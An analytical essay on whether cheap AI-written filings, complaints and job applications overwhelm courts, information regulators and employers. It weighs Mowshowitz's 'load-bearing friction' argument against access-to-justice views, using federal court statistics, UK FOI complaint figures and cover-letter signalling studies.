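# Will cheap AI output overwhelm institutions built on effortful applications, filings and complaints?

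## What effort screens out, and two views of what AI does to it

Courts, employers, public bodies, universities, scientific journals and software projects all receive written requests from strangers, such as lawsuits, job applications, complaints, demands for official records, manuscripts and reports of security flaws. These institutions have a limited number of people to read them. They could often manage without strict limits on submissions because a passable complaint or application took hours of work and required some skill and sometimes a lawyer's fee. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, now produce the same text in seconds. Some observers expect this to overwhelm institutions that relied on the effort. Others expect the institutions to adapt, or see much of the new demand as welcome because it comes from people with good claims who previously lacked the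 time, skill or money to make them.

In this debate, friction means the time, money, skill or annoyance it takes to do something that is allowed. It limits how many requests institutions have to read and gives them some indication of who is serious or able.

### The arithmetic of a filing

Suppose someone has a $300 claim against a public office and a 5% chance of winning it. On average the claim is worth $15 (0.05 × 300). If preparing it takes an evening that the claimant values at $40, filing loses $25 on average, so a sensible person doesn't file. If AI cuts the cost to $2, filing gains $13 on average. The claim is no better than before, but deciding it still takes an official an hour, which the claimant doesn't pay for.

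People file when the chance of success times the sum at stake exceeds the cost of filing. For a $300 claim, a filing cost of $40 deters everyone whose chance of success is below about 13%, while a cost of $2 deters only those below about 0.7%.

Strong claims also come in when the cost of filing falls. Someone with an 80% chance of recovering $45 holds a claim worth $36, so at a cost of $40 that person didn't file either. People decide whether to file by comparing the expected gain with the cost, and merit is only one part of that comparison. The effort required also varies from person to person. An evening's work for a fluent writer may take two weeks for someone who reads poorly and has two jobs. Much of the argument about AI is about which of these people the new claimants will be.

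Professionals did some of the old screening, at no cost to the institution. In Simple Justice's *Tuesday Talk* (2026), a practising lawyer recalls not wanting to spend time, or clients' money, on unproductive work. Clients who rely on ChatGPT never encounter that reluctance, so the judge is the first person to tell them their case is hopeless.

Friction also conveys information. A costly signal is an act that is harder, or less worthwhile, for people who lack the quality it shows, so observers can learn something from it. If a tailored cover letter takes three hours to research and write, an applicant who badly wants one particular job will write it, but an applicant who is trying 200 employers would need 600 hours and won't. A tailored letter, even a clumsy one, is therefore evidence that the applicant wants the job. Once a tailored letter takes a minute, both applicants send one, and the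 employer can no longer use it to tell them apart, however well written it is.

An institution can suffer one of these losses without the other. Polish might no longer be a clue to competence at a journal that receives the same number of manuscripts as before. A court might receive far more claims but lose little information, since it is supposed to decide on evidence and law, not on how hard the plaintiff worked.

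### Mowshowitz's levels of friction

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, develops the worry into a general theory in *Levels of Friction* (2025). He starts from an observation he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander, that trivial inconveniences change what people do far more than their size would suggest. He then ranks activities by how hard they are to do in practice.

| Level | What it covers |
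|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic, the default, required or heavily subsidised |
| 1 | Legal, advertised everywhere, almost no obstacles |
| 2 | Available and mostly safe, but annoying to get |
| 3 | Illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status |
| 4 | Illegal, with real efforts to stop or ruin the offender (murder) |
| 5 | Things the world will mobilise to prevent (terrorism, nuclear weapons) |
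| 6 | Physically impossible |

The ranking reflects how an activity is treated in practice rather than its formal legal status, so enough obstruction can push a nominally legal activity, such as building a house, up to level 3 or 4. Small moves at the bottom of the scale matter too. American sports gambling, his example, went from level 2 to level 1 when betting apps and their advertising spread, and participation rose sharply. He thinks the change was a mistake and would make gambling annoying again without banning it.

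He calls friction load-bearing when a system depends on it to work, so that removing it forces the system to change. He gives five reasons a system might depend on friction. Friction can hold back plainly harmful acts. It can protect an offer that would be ruinous if people exploited it at scale, such as a generous returns policy or an inbox open to the whole world. It can make an act a costly signal, as with a handwritten thank-you note or four years at college. It can ration something scarce where charging a price would be impractical or socially unacceptable (he mentions job applications). And it can keep alternatives in balance, since making only one of them easier shifts people's choices toward it. Rationing and signalling matter most for filings and applications.

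In Mowshowitz's account, AI moves many tasks from level 2 to level 1, or so close to effortless that they might as well be at level 0. He thinks schooling breaks first, because essays were assigned to make students write them and the friction "was the point". Lawsuits come next. Suing someone is expensive and annoying, and the legal system was built on the assumption that it would stay that way. If AI handles the paperwork, many more suits become worth bringing, threats to sue become credible, and rules that nobody bothered to enforce start to be enforced. The courts, he writes, "plausibly break from the strain". In hiring, applying used to be so tedious that most people applied for far fewer jobs than they should have, which let employers advertise a post and consider whoever replied. He says this has already ended in software, where applying through a public portal gets nowhere and candidates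 need some route that is still hard. He argues from incentives and illustrates the argument with cases, but offers no figures.

An obvious reply is that defendants, judges and recruiters can use AI as well. Mowshowitz accepts that this helps but calls it "a highly incomplete solution", and the essay leaves his reasons unstated. His later newsletters supply some. In *AI #143* (2025) he discussed Objector, a service that finds policy grounds for opposing a neighbour's planning application and drafts the letter. He saw four ways this could go:

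- AI answers the objections as cheaply as it raises them, which works if the rules and the officials are reasonable.
- Nobody can answer them efficiently, and building stops.
- Officials start to discount any objection that cost its author nothing, where the law lets them.
- Things get bad enough that the law improves.

He guessed the second for the short term, because local governments have to consider every objection and nobody will let them reply with AI.

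By *AI #156 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz was more relaxed about length alone. An employment lawyer had described workplace grievances that were once the length of an email and now run to about 30 pages. Mowshowitz replied that the recipient can have AI reduce the 30 pages to a paragraph and query the rest when necessary, which might even be an improvement. He was more bothered by "magic words", phrases that oblige an institution to spend money once somebody uses them. A customer who cites Regulation E, the American rule on errors in electronic payments, sets off a process that costs the bank about $200, according to an exchange he reproduces. Few customers knew the phrase, which limited how often banks had to pay for the process, but a language model can supply all such phrases. Even here he expected institutions to adjust. Banks will use AI to bring down the $200 cost, and if everyone demands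 due process all the time, the courts will redefine how much process is due.

Together, these posts suggest that using AI to process submissions works well when recipients may choose how to read them, but poorly when the law dictates the response. For example, an employer can skim applications, but a planning authority with a duty to consider each objection cannot lawfully do the same. The original essay does not make this distinction.

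Mowshowitz's first principle is that friction is bad by default, and he would gladly hand his own paperwork to a machine. He does not claim that AI will break every system, and he thinks the collapse of some could be good, including for actual education. The essay does not discuss requests for official records or public comments on proposed regulations, and his closest later example is the planning objections. He does not want to restore the old drudgery. Where a system needs friction, he would usually add a new kind, ideally a payment, because money at least goes to someone while wasted time benefits nobody. He wrote in *AI #160* (2026) that the worst case for unwanted bot messages is a list of approved senders plus a small fee for everyone else.

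In the filing example, a fee filters claims better than effort did. A $20 fee would raise the cost of an AI-written claim from $2 to $22. That would keep out the long shot worth $15 but let in the sound claim worth $36, which the old $40 of effort excluded. The office would also have $20 towards the hour of work. However, the fee would still shut out a near-certain claim for $20, and one reader of the essay's LessWrong edition raised the standard objection that money is always a bigger obstacle for people who have less of it.

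### The case for adaptation and access

The legal scholar Yonathan Arbel expects much the same flood as Mowshowitz but welcomes part of it. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), he predicts a "litigation boom" and calls it the desired effect of cheap legal technology, so far as it comes from people who cannot now get to court. By one estimate he cites, Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year. About three-quarters of low-income Americans have significant civil legal problems, and 92% of those problems get little or no legal aid. Lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, and a common dispute costs between $2,754 and $6,370. He warns that estimates in this field are notoriously unreliable, but the unmet need would matter even if it were far smaller than these figures suggest.

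He also thinks such figures understate how many claims AI could release, because most grievances end long before anyone asks what a lawyer would charge. In the sociological model he draws on, a person must first recognise an injury, then attribute it to somebody, and then see it as grounds for a legal claim. Poorer and less educated people drop out more at each stage. To test the idea, he asked ChatGPT about a landlord who wanted a tenant to pay for removing mould. It replied that landlords are usually responsible for keeping a home habitable, and suggested reading the lease and considering a lawyer. This reply is too generic to teach a lawyer anything, but it takes the tenant through all three stages for free.

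For people without a lawyer, the realistic alternative to legal AI is often to do nothing, which poor households do twice as often as middle-income ones. Critics tend to compare the AI with a competent lawyer instead. Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* ("pro se" is the American term for going to court without a lawyer) quotes a speaker who argues that if an imperfect tool might let people navigate their own case, policymakers have to count that benefit. The experience of one litigant, in a news report that Simple Justice reproduces, supports both sides. He used ChatGPT and Claude to bring a new federal complaint, made 50 further filings alongside it, and said AI had given him "the only path forward".

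Arbel acknowledges that the old barriers also deterred harassment and abuse. Firms that buy consumer debts generally don't sue over sums below $500, and often not below $1,000, because it isn't worth the trouble. Easier filing makes those smaller suits more worthwhile too. He says nobody can predict the net effect with confidence, which seems right and is a problem for both camps.

A second line of argument disputes the assumption that the time an official needs to review a submission is fixed. Giving officials AI tools too is one way to shorten it. Arbel wants courts to build AI into case management and judges' chambers, subject to testing, before a surge in filings forces them to. A Stanford team led by a researcher named Engstrom is prototyping such tools for the Los Angeles courts, according to Stanford Law School, including an automated review of the filings that creditors submit to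 win debt cases by default. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* urges officials to use AI on requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the American law that gives the public a right to federal records. The backlog of those requests grew from 69,000 in 2010 to nearly 270,000 in 2024. Most of that period preceded ChatGPT, so at least some of the backlog has older causes than AI.

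The other way is to improve what arrives. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI's Answer to Bad FOIA Requests* argues that people could use AI to write sharper requests, which need fewer rounds of clarification. Federal agencies receive more than a million requests a year, so the advocacy group thinks this could free hundreds of thousands of hours. AI could plausibly save time on each request, but an office's total workload also depends on how many requests it gets. If better drafting halves the time each request takes, the workload still rises once requests more than double.

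Institutions can also change what they ask for. No law requires employers to rely on cover letters, and supervised tests and recommendations from trusted colleagues are still hard to fake. Mowshowitz predicts these substitutions too, so the disagreement is mostly about how quickly they will happen and who loses in the meantime.

Courts have kept working through past surges in cases. Arbel explains this with "legal thermostats": when cases pile up, judges and legislators tighten a rule until fewer are filed. After prisoners' lawsuits spiked in the early 1990s, Congress passed a statute that helped make prisoners exhaust the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to show at the outset that their claim was plausible, largely because the later exchange of evidence had become so expensive.

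This is good evidence against collapse, but much weaker evidence that absorption is painless. The research Arbel cites found that the two decisions had little effect on filing except among people without lawyers, who also saw more of their cases dismissed. He fears that these people, whom AI is supposed to help, will "overcome initial barriers only to crash on ever more limited rights". So the historical argument, as its most careful advocate makes it, supports Mowshowitz's prediction that the system will have to change, and differs only on how dramatic the change will look.

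### Where the two views part

Everyone in this debate accepts that filings have become far easier to produce. One open question is whether their volume will exceed institutions' capacity, which depends on two often conflated quantities, the number of filings and the time each one takes to process. Mowshowitz expects growth in the number of filings to outweigh any time saved on each one, at least where the law restricts how officials may respond. Advocates of AI for courts and agencies are counting on the time savings to be large enough to keep up.

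Another question is how much information the old effort carried. If cover letters and essays mostly showed who had free evenings and a good education, readers lose little when that signal disappears, and the change may be fairer to applicants. If they identified able and committed applicants, employers and universities will choose worse until they find a replacement.

The last question is whether the remedies work without doing too much harm. A fee, a filter or a stricter rule can nearly always reduce the number of submissions. It is harder to keep out the 5% claim for $300 without also keeping out the 80% claim for $45, which the old system failed to do.

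## Are courts and public bodies receiving more than they can handle?

Courts and public bodies usually have to answer whatever they receive, including any valid request for records under a freedom of information (FOI) law. So if easily produced AI text overwhelms any institutions, it should overwhelm these first.

### A search across twelve countries

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, made the widest search so far for signs of agentic flooding, their term for an AI-caused surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a government service. Their definition of "agents" includes ordinary chatbots.

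They had a language model search the web in 12 countries, covering the same 13 areas of government in each, and list services that might have a problem. This produced 2,288 candidates. A service stayed in the dataset only if it met three criteria:

- AI could plausibly make submissions to it easier, in some specific way.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- An official or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

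Software did most of the screening, and one of the researchers reviewed its recommendations. The researchers kept 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions, fewer than 4% of the candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources such as news outlets did in the other 26. Courts and legal services formed the largest group, with 19 cases.

The number of requests rose in 60% of the cases, while requests became longer or more complex in 90%. Both happened in half the cases, so only eight of the 84 services were getting more requests of the usual length and complexity. In the German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. A cap on the number of letters per person would not limit their length. The 90% figure may partly reflect which cases officials notice, however, because they can easily recognise a rambling chatbot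 letter but can't tell whether a chatbot filled in a short online form.

Schmitz and colleagues call the effects so far moderate. They found overworked staff, requests for bigger budgets and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but nothing worse than earlier surges such as mass comment campaigns. The more serious cases included objections to Dutch property valuations, civil claims in Britain and South Korea, and cases in the German social courts, where some courts blamed AI for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. In these services a successful claim is worth money or forces the authority to act, and demand had been kept down mainly by the difficulty of claiming. Mowshowitz's account of load-bearing friction would predict trouble in such services.

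Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They included only cases in which somebody had already blamed AI, so they missed surges that nobody commented on. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those series started rising before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI were not involved, many officials in different countries must have made the same mistake independently. But officials read the same news about AI and could easily share a mistaken explanation. The survey is good evidence that officials in many countries believe they have this problem and are mostly coping with it.

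### Lawsuits without lawyers

American federal courts have much better records. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) uses more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, somebody represented themselves in about 11% of cases. That share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025.

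Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose cases roughly doubled, while cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise. In all but six states, the 2025 figure was higher than in any year before ChatGPT. This is roughly what one would expect if a writing tool had become available everywhere at once.

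Each case also adds more entries to the docket, the court's running list of what the parties file and the judge orders. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were producing 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that increase came from the larger number of cases, since entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3. Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5.

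Although the federal courts now have a much heavier load, these cases have so far taken no longer to finish. About the same proportion end within 180 days as before the pandemic, even though Congress fixes the number of judges and, according to Shah and Levy, current guidance stops judges from drafting opinions with AI. Perhaps many of the new entries need little attention, or judges and their staff are spending less time on each. Delays could still appear, because entries per case began rising only in 2025.

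Filing a federal case costs $405, about twice the typical fee in a state court, and AI does not reduce that. Federal judges can waive the fee for people who cannot afford it. Shah and Levy's counts do not separate the plaintiffs who paid from those who got a waiver, so they cannot show whether the fee holds back AI-assisted claims. For someone with a waiver, AI may have removed most of the remaining effort of suing. A judge who grants a waiver must also dismiss the case if it turns out to be frivolous, so waivers create some screening work.

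To look for AI use directly, Shah and Levy ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The share flagged then rose from 1% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the true figure for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people representing themselves, but the archive it came from has too few from people representing themselves. If they use AI more than lawyers do, the figures understate how common it is.

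### Did AI cause the rise?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes nearly all of this. It points out that filings began to climb in 2021, well before ChatGPT, as household debt was growing, and that federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public pulled back in 2025. It also argues that AI detectors are unreliable and that calling people without lawyers a "burden" blames them for using the only help they can afford.

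Shah and Levy write that they cannot show that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access to the tools at the same time, leaving no comparison group. Georgetown Law still has some reason to complain, because the paper's conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven" without qualification.

Readers can check the objection about timing against the paper's figures, which come from two sets of records. In the court administration's statistics, the self-represented share was near 11% before the rise. The share is higher in the Federal Judicial Center's case database, partly because Shah and Levy could remove more mass litigation from it.

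| Fiscal year | Court administration | Case database |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 11% | 14.1% |
| 2020 | about 11% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | about 11% | 12.5% |
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

In the case database, the share began to rise in 2021, but by 2022 it had only returned to its 2019 level. The growth that needs explaining came later, mostly in 2024 and 2025.

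Debt explains less than Georgetown Law suggests. It argues that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot pay for a lawyer. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but their numbers fell. A collector chasing a $2,000 credit card bill, its own example, would normally sue in a state court anyway. Hardship can also create plaintiffs, in disputes over foreclosure or lost jobs, so the economy may still have contributed. Georgetown Law adds that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, around the time of the Great Recession. Shah and Levy describe the share as stable at about 11% in those years. If Georgetown Law's figures are right, a bad economy can raise the share substantially without AI.

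Weaker federal enforcement is a more likely cause of part of the increase. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or cut back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation. Self-represented suits grew in those areas, and the largest jump came in 2025. But the self-represented share had already risen by three points in fiscal 2024, which ended before the change of administration.

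The detector flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, which largely answers Georgetown Law's concerns that such tools wrongly flag human writing and that nobody had tested this one on legal text. If the detector misses paraphrased AI text, the true share of AI-drafted complaints is higher. A more serious limit is that detecting AI text in a complaint doesn't show whether the plaintiff would have sued without AI.

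Georgetown Law is right that people without lawyers are not the only source of extra work. Shah and Levy call filings by represented parties essentially flat, but their totals imply that represented parties filed about 12,900 more cases in 2025 than in an average year before AI, or roughly 40% of all the growth. AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise in self-represented suits, though nobody has measured how much. No other explanation fits the type of case, the geography and the timing as well.

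### Are more people getting justice?

More lawsuits would be good news for Arbel and others who worry about unmet legal need, if some of them succeed. Among the self-represented cases Shah and Levy studied that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% of outcomes to 23%, dismissals by a judge rose from 60% to 63%, and other losses fell from 19% to 13%. Outright wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law cites the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as improvements but leaves out the rise in dismissals, which offsets half of the fall in losses and reduces the net gain to about three points.

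The absolute numbers are more encouraging. Settlements in this group rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500, so there were two or three more dismissals for each additional settlement. The settlement terms are unknown, and some may have been worth very little, but several hundred more people each quarter got something they were willing to accept.

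Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, reached a gloomier result by examining complaints that read as if AI had drafted them. He identified them in civil rights and certain other statutory cases by comparing their writing style with that of complaints from before the technology spread. Excluding complaints on standard forms, about 14% of the recent ones stood out. These contained more citations and came disproportionately from first-time filers. Judges were more likely to dismiss them, and they ended at earlier stages.

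The two studies are compatible. If AI-drafted complaints are a minority, they can do worse than average without changing the overall pattern much. Cohen-Sasson's finding also doesn't show that AI made anyone's case weaker. People who file recognisable chatbot prose probably had less help of other kinds, and many might otherwise have filed nothing. For them the fair comparison is with not filing, as advocates of legal AI insist. But a plaintiff whose case is dismissed still loses time and perhaps the $405 filing fee, and the defendant and the court also have to spend time or money on the case.

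A surge in filings can come from people with reasonable claims, as it did in Vermont. Self-represented filings in its federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration agency to decide their long-pending applications, which in some cases had waited two years or more. One widely shared Reddit guide, which Shah and Levy reproduce, recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to polish it. The agency's delays created the demand for these petitions, and cheap drafting made it easier to take them to court.

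### Cases that don't exist

Language models sometimes produce hallucinated citations, which refer to cases or laws that don't exist. Whoever receives one has to search for the source and then confirm that it isn't just hard to find, which can take far longer than generating the citation did. Because any citation could be invented, the many citations in Cohen-Sasson's AI-flagged complaints add to the work of reading them even when all of them are real.

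Lawyers were among the first caught filing false citations from AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on six fake cases generated by ChatGPT. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court in London heard together two cases involving false citations. In one, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court warned that lawyers who do this risk contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

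The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It includes only invented material that a judge noticed and wrote about, so its total depends on how carefully judges check as well as on how often people submit it.

Shah and Levy report that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI in a filing. Such rules work best on lawyers because they can lose their licences. Judges can also fine self-represented litigants, but fines are unlikely to deter those who have no money, and many of these litigants sincerely believe what the chatbot told them. Courts can require people who sue repeatedly to get permission before each new filing. Schmitz and colleagues note that such litigants used to be rare enough to handle one at a time, and expect AI to make them more common.

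The problem has spread beyond the courts. Lipson, in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, reports that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, blames laws and rulings invented by AI for growing delays. The ombudsman's own *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* treats complaints drafted with AI as an opportunity as well as a challenge.

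### Complaints and requests for records

The clearest backlog is at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints in England, Wales and Northern Ireland from people who think a public authority has wrongly withheld information. Warren Seddon, its director for freedom of information, told a committee of MPs in May 2026 that complaints had risen from 7,639 to 10,713 in a year, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Growth of 20% to 25% over five years used to be normal. He said open cases had risen from under 1,500 to nearly 4,000, and new complaints were waiting eight months before anyone started work on them. He expected the wait to reach 16 months by the end of the financial year.

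Seddon thought AI was probably responsible, because the rise was so sudden and so many complaints bodies were seeing it at once. But he told the MPs that "the hard evidence is not there". The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says only that AI "may explain" the increase in requests during 2025. The regulator also tells authorities that they must still answer valid requests written by AI, even those that cite rulings that do not exist.

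Freedom of information (FOI) requests seem to have grown much less than complaints about them. *Written Evidence submitted Ben Worthy, Birkbeck College, University of London (WRP 25)* reports a survey in which local government FOI officers guessed that people had used AI for 5% of requests in 2025 and 11% in 2026. The officers found these requests longer and slower to handle. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026) reports that requests in Scotland rose by 13% to 111,241 in 2025-26, while appeals to the Commissioner rose by 83%, from 593 to 1,084. It names AI-supported appeals as a contributor.

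Seddon offers a plausible reason for the difference. People who used to give up after a refusal now ask a chatbot what to do next, and it drafts a formal appeal. The Scottish numbers imply that appeals rose from about six per thousand requests to about ten. Together with the growth in requests, that was enough to nearly double the regulator's caseload. Offices that handle appeals are therefore much more exposed than the total number of requests would suggest, because their workload can rise sharply when only a few more people appeal.

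Many of the people who persist are right. The Scottish commissioner found wholly or partly for the requester in 77% of decisions, and the ICO upholds about 55% of complaints at least in part. Because the queues are so long, the ICO's rate may not yet reflect the newest complaints. If the rate holds for those too, authorities that wrongly refused requests used to benefit from people giving up.

Elsewhere there is less evidence that AI is causing the increase. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints about English councils and care services in 2025-26, up 33%, the steepest rise in a decade, and stresses systemic faults in local services. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* links record demand to people feeling let down by health and government services. The Property Ombudsman received 58% more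 complaints about letting agents between November 2025 and February 2026 than a year earlier. It attributed the rise to a new law that had made tenants more aware of their rights, according to Letting Agent Today's *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (2026). For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI. Poor services and new rights give people reasons to complain, and AI makes complaining easier, so the causes may be hard to separate even with better data.

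Whether a surge becomes a backlog depends a good deal on who pays for the staff. The Housing Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about social landlords in England, charges them an annual fee. With complaints still rising, it raised the fee by a fifth, from £8.03 to £9.64, and promised to resolve 80% of cases within a year. The ICO cannot pass on the cost of FOI complaints. Seddon told MPs that its indicative budget was slightly down in cash terms, so it would have somewhat fewer people to deal with about 60% more work.

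## Do applications, essays and letters still tell the reader anything?

Employers, unlike courts, can ignore most of what they receive. The hard part for them is deciding whom to interview, and cover letters used to help with that.

### How effort becomes evidence

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard account of costly signals in 1973, with education as his main example. It applies equally well to letters. Suppose an employer cannot tell which applicants are able, and being thought able is worth 4 to an applicant. Writing a good letter takes time and effort worth 2 to an able applicant and 6 to a weaker one. The able applicant gains 2 by writing the letter, while the weaker one would lose 2 and so doesn't write it. Only able people write good letters, so the employer can treat a good letter as proof of ability even if its contents are useless.

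If AI cuts the effort of writing a good letter to 0.1 for both able and weaker applicants, a weaker applicant can gain 3.9 by passing for an able one. Everyone then writes a good letter, so the employer learns nothing from it and has to treat every applicant as average. If half of the applicants are able, being thought average is worth 2, which leaves everyone with 1.9 after subtracting the effort of the letter. Able applicants had 2 before, so they lose only 0.1. They lose more when they are rarer. If only one applicant in four is able, being thought average is worth 1, and able applicants drop from 2 to 0.9.

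Letters can still separate able applicants from weaker ones when AI makes writing easier. Suppose a good letter could win an applicant a benefit worth 4 units of effort, and AI cut the effort of writing one to 1 unit for able applicants and 5 for weaker ones. The weaker applicants still wouldn't write, and readers could learn as much from a letter as before. The signal starts to fail when weaker applicants can produce a good letter with less than 4 units of effort.

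### What happened on Freelancer.com

Much of the best evidence comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. The study used a language model to score how closely proposals engaged with the job, and marked down text that a worker had pasted from an earlier application.

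Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal more closely by one standard deviation (a measure of how much proposals typically differ) helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers spent only a minute and a half on an average application, but the same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when spending longer, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This fits Spence's model well. By 2024, one standard deviation was worth only $11 to $15, even though it represented a bigger difference in tailoring because proposals varied more. Tailoring also no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals drafted with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

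To estimate how this could affect hiring, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market without the proposals. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they are hired less often when employers choose mostly on price. Wages fall by 5%, and the combined gains of workers and employers fall by 1%. Workers bear the loss, while employers gain very slightly because their savings on wages outweigh the effect of weaker hires.

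The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT and assumes that nothing replaces the lost signal. Its employers can judge applicants only by price and visible characteristics such as reputation, and by the model's estimate those characteristics explain about 3% of the variation in ability. The result is best read as an estimate of the damage if employers never adapt. In the real market, the share of jobs that employers filled was 97% of its earlier level after ChatGPT, and the completion rate hardly changed. Those figures are reassuring about the number of matches but are little evidence of whether the best applicants got the jobs.

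Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers on Freelancer.com adapted after April 2023, when the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that drafts a cover letter for any job. The link between how closely a letter was tailored to the job and whether the employer started a private chat with the applicant fell by 52%. The link between these chats and a worker's reputation score, which reflects past reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs filled or completed.

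Employers also became less impressed by tailored letters from workers who had not used the button. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for the AI-assisted ones. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who still wrote their own letters probably gained less from the effort too.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same website and overlapping periods. Employers on that site also have an unusually good substitute for letters in workers' reputations. Galdin and Silbert find the same shift towards reputation. Among applications that employers seem to have considered, one standard deviation more reputation was worth $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. Workers who have never been hired on the site have no reviews, and they sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT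 and 21% afterwards. A growing share of applications therefore comes from people who depend on their letters, which employers now discount.

Readers may still learn something from how people edit the AI's draft. More than three-quarters of the AI-assisted letters went out within a minute of the click. When workers spent about three minutes longer editing than they usually did, their chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that the editing may not be the cause, since people probably take more care over jobs that suit them. Part of the old signal remains only if employers were responding to the edited text rather than to a profile that happened to suit the job.

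### Does better writing hide ability or reveal it?

The argument so far assumes that employers valued good letters as evidence of effort. They may also have valued them because clear writing makes it easier to see what someone can do. An employer can mistake a good welder with a muddled résumé for a bad one, and fixing the résumé corrects that mistake.

van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, call these the "signaling view" and the "clarity view", and tested them on 480,948 people joining an online job market in 2021. A random half got software that flagged errors and suggested better wording as they wrote their profiles. They were 8% more likely to find work. If the software had merely disguised weak workers, employers should have been disappointed. Instead, they privately rated the two groups almost identically,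 at 8.84 and 8.835 out of ten.

This large, well-designed experiment is good evidence that polish can help both workers and employers. However, the software only corrected what workers had written, so it could not invent an interest in the job. Few employers in 2021 also had reason to suspect a well-written profile. Over four-fifths of the workers analysed came from countries where English is not the main language, so many knew what they wanted to say but had trouble writing it in English.

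ChatGPT seems to have a different effect on letters from fluent writers. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write application letters to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. Only some could use ChatGPT. Recruiters who didn't know about the experiment gave that group's letters higher marks, especially those from weaker applicants, but were no keener to interview the applicants. ChatGPT improved the standard parts, such as introductions, but did little for the section on why the applicant wanted the job, which recruiters cared about most. It also removed grammatical errors but made the text harder to read by using longer words. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

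In a second experiment, 401 recruiters could not tell which letters came from students who had ChatGPT. When told, they rated the best letters higher if a person had written them unaided. Recruiters apparently still want to reward effort but can't detect it from the text.

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. In their model, readers make more mistakes if AI mostly helps people who don't know the subject, because everyone's writing becomes more alike. Readers make fewer mistakes if experts gain much more from AI, because experts know what to ask for and which suggestions are wrong, so their writing pulls further ahead. A small advantage for experts isn't enough, because it has to outweigh the noise from differences in AI skill that are unrelated to expertise.

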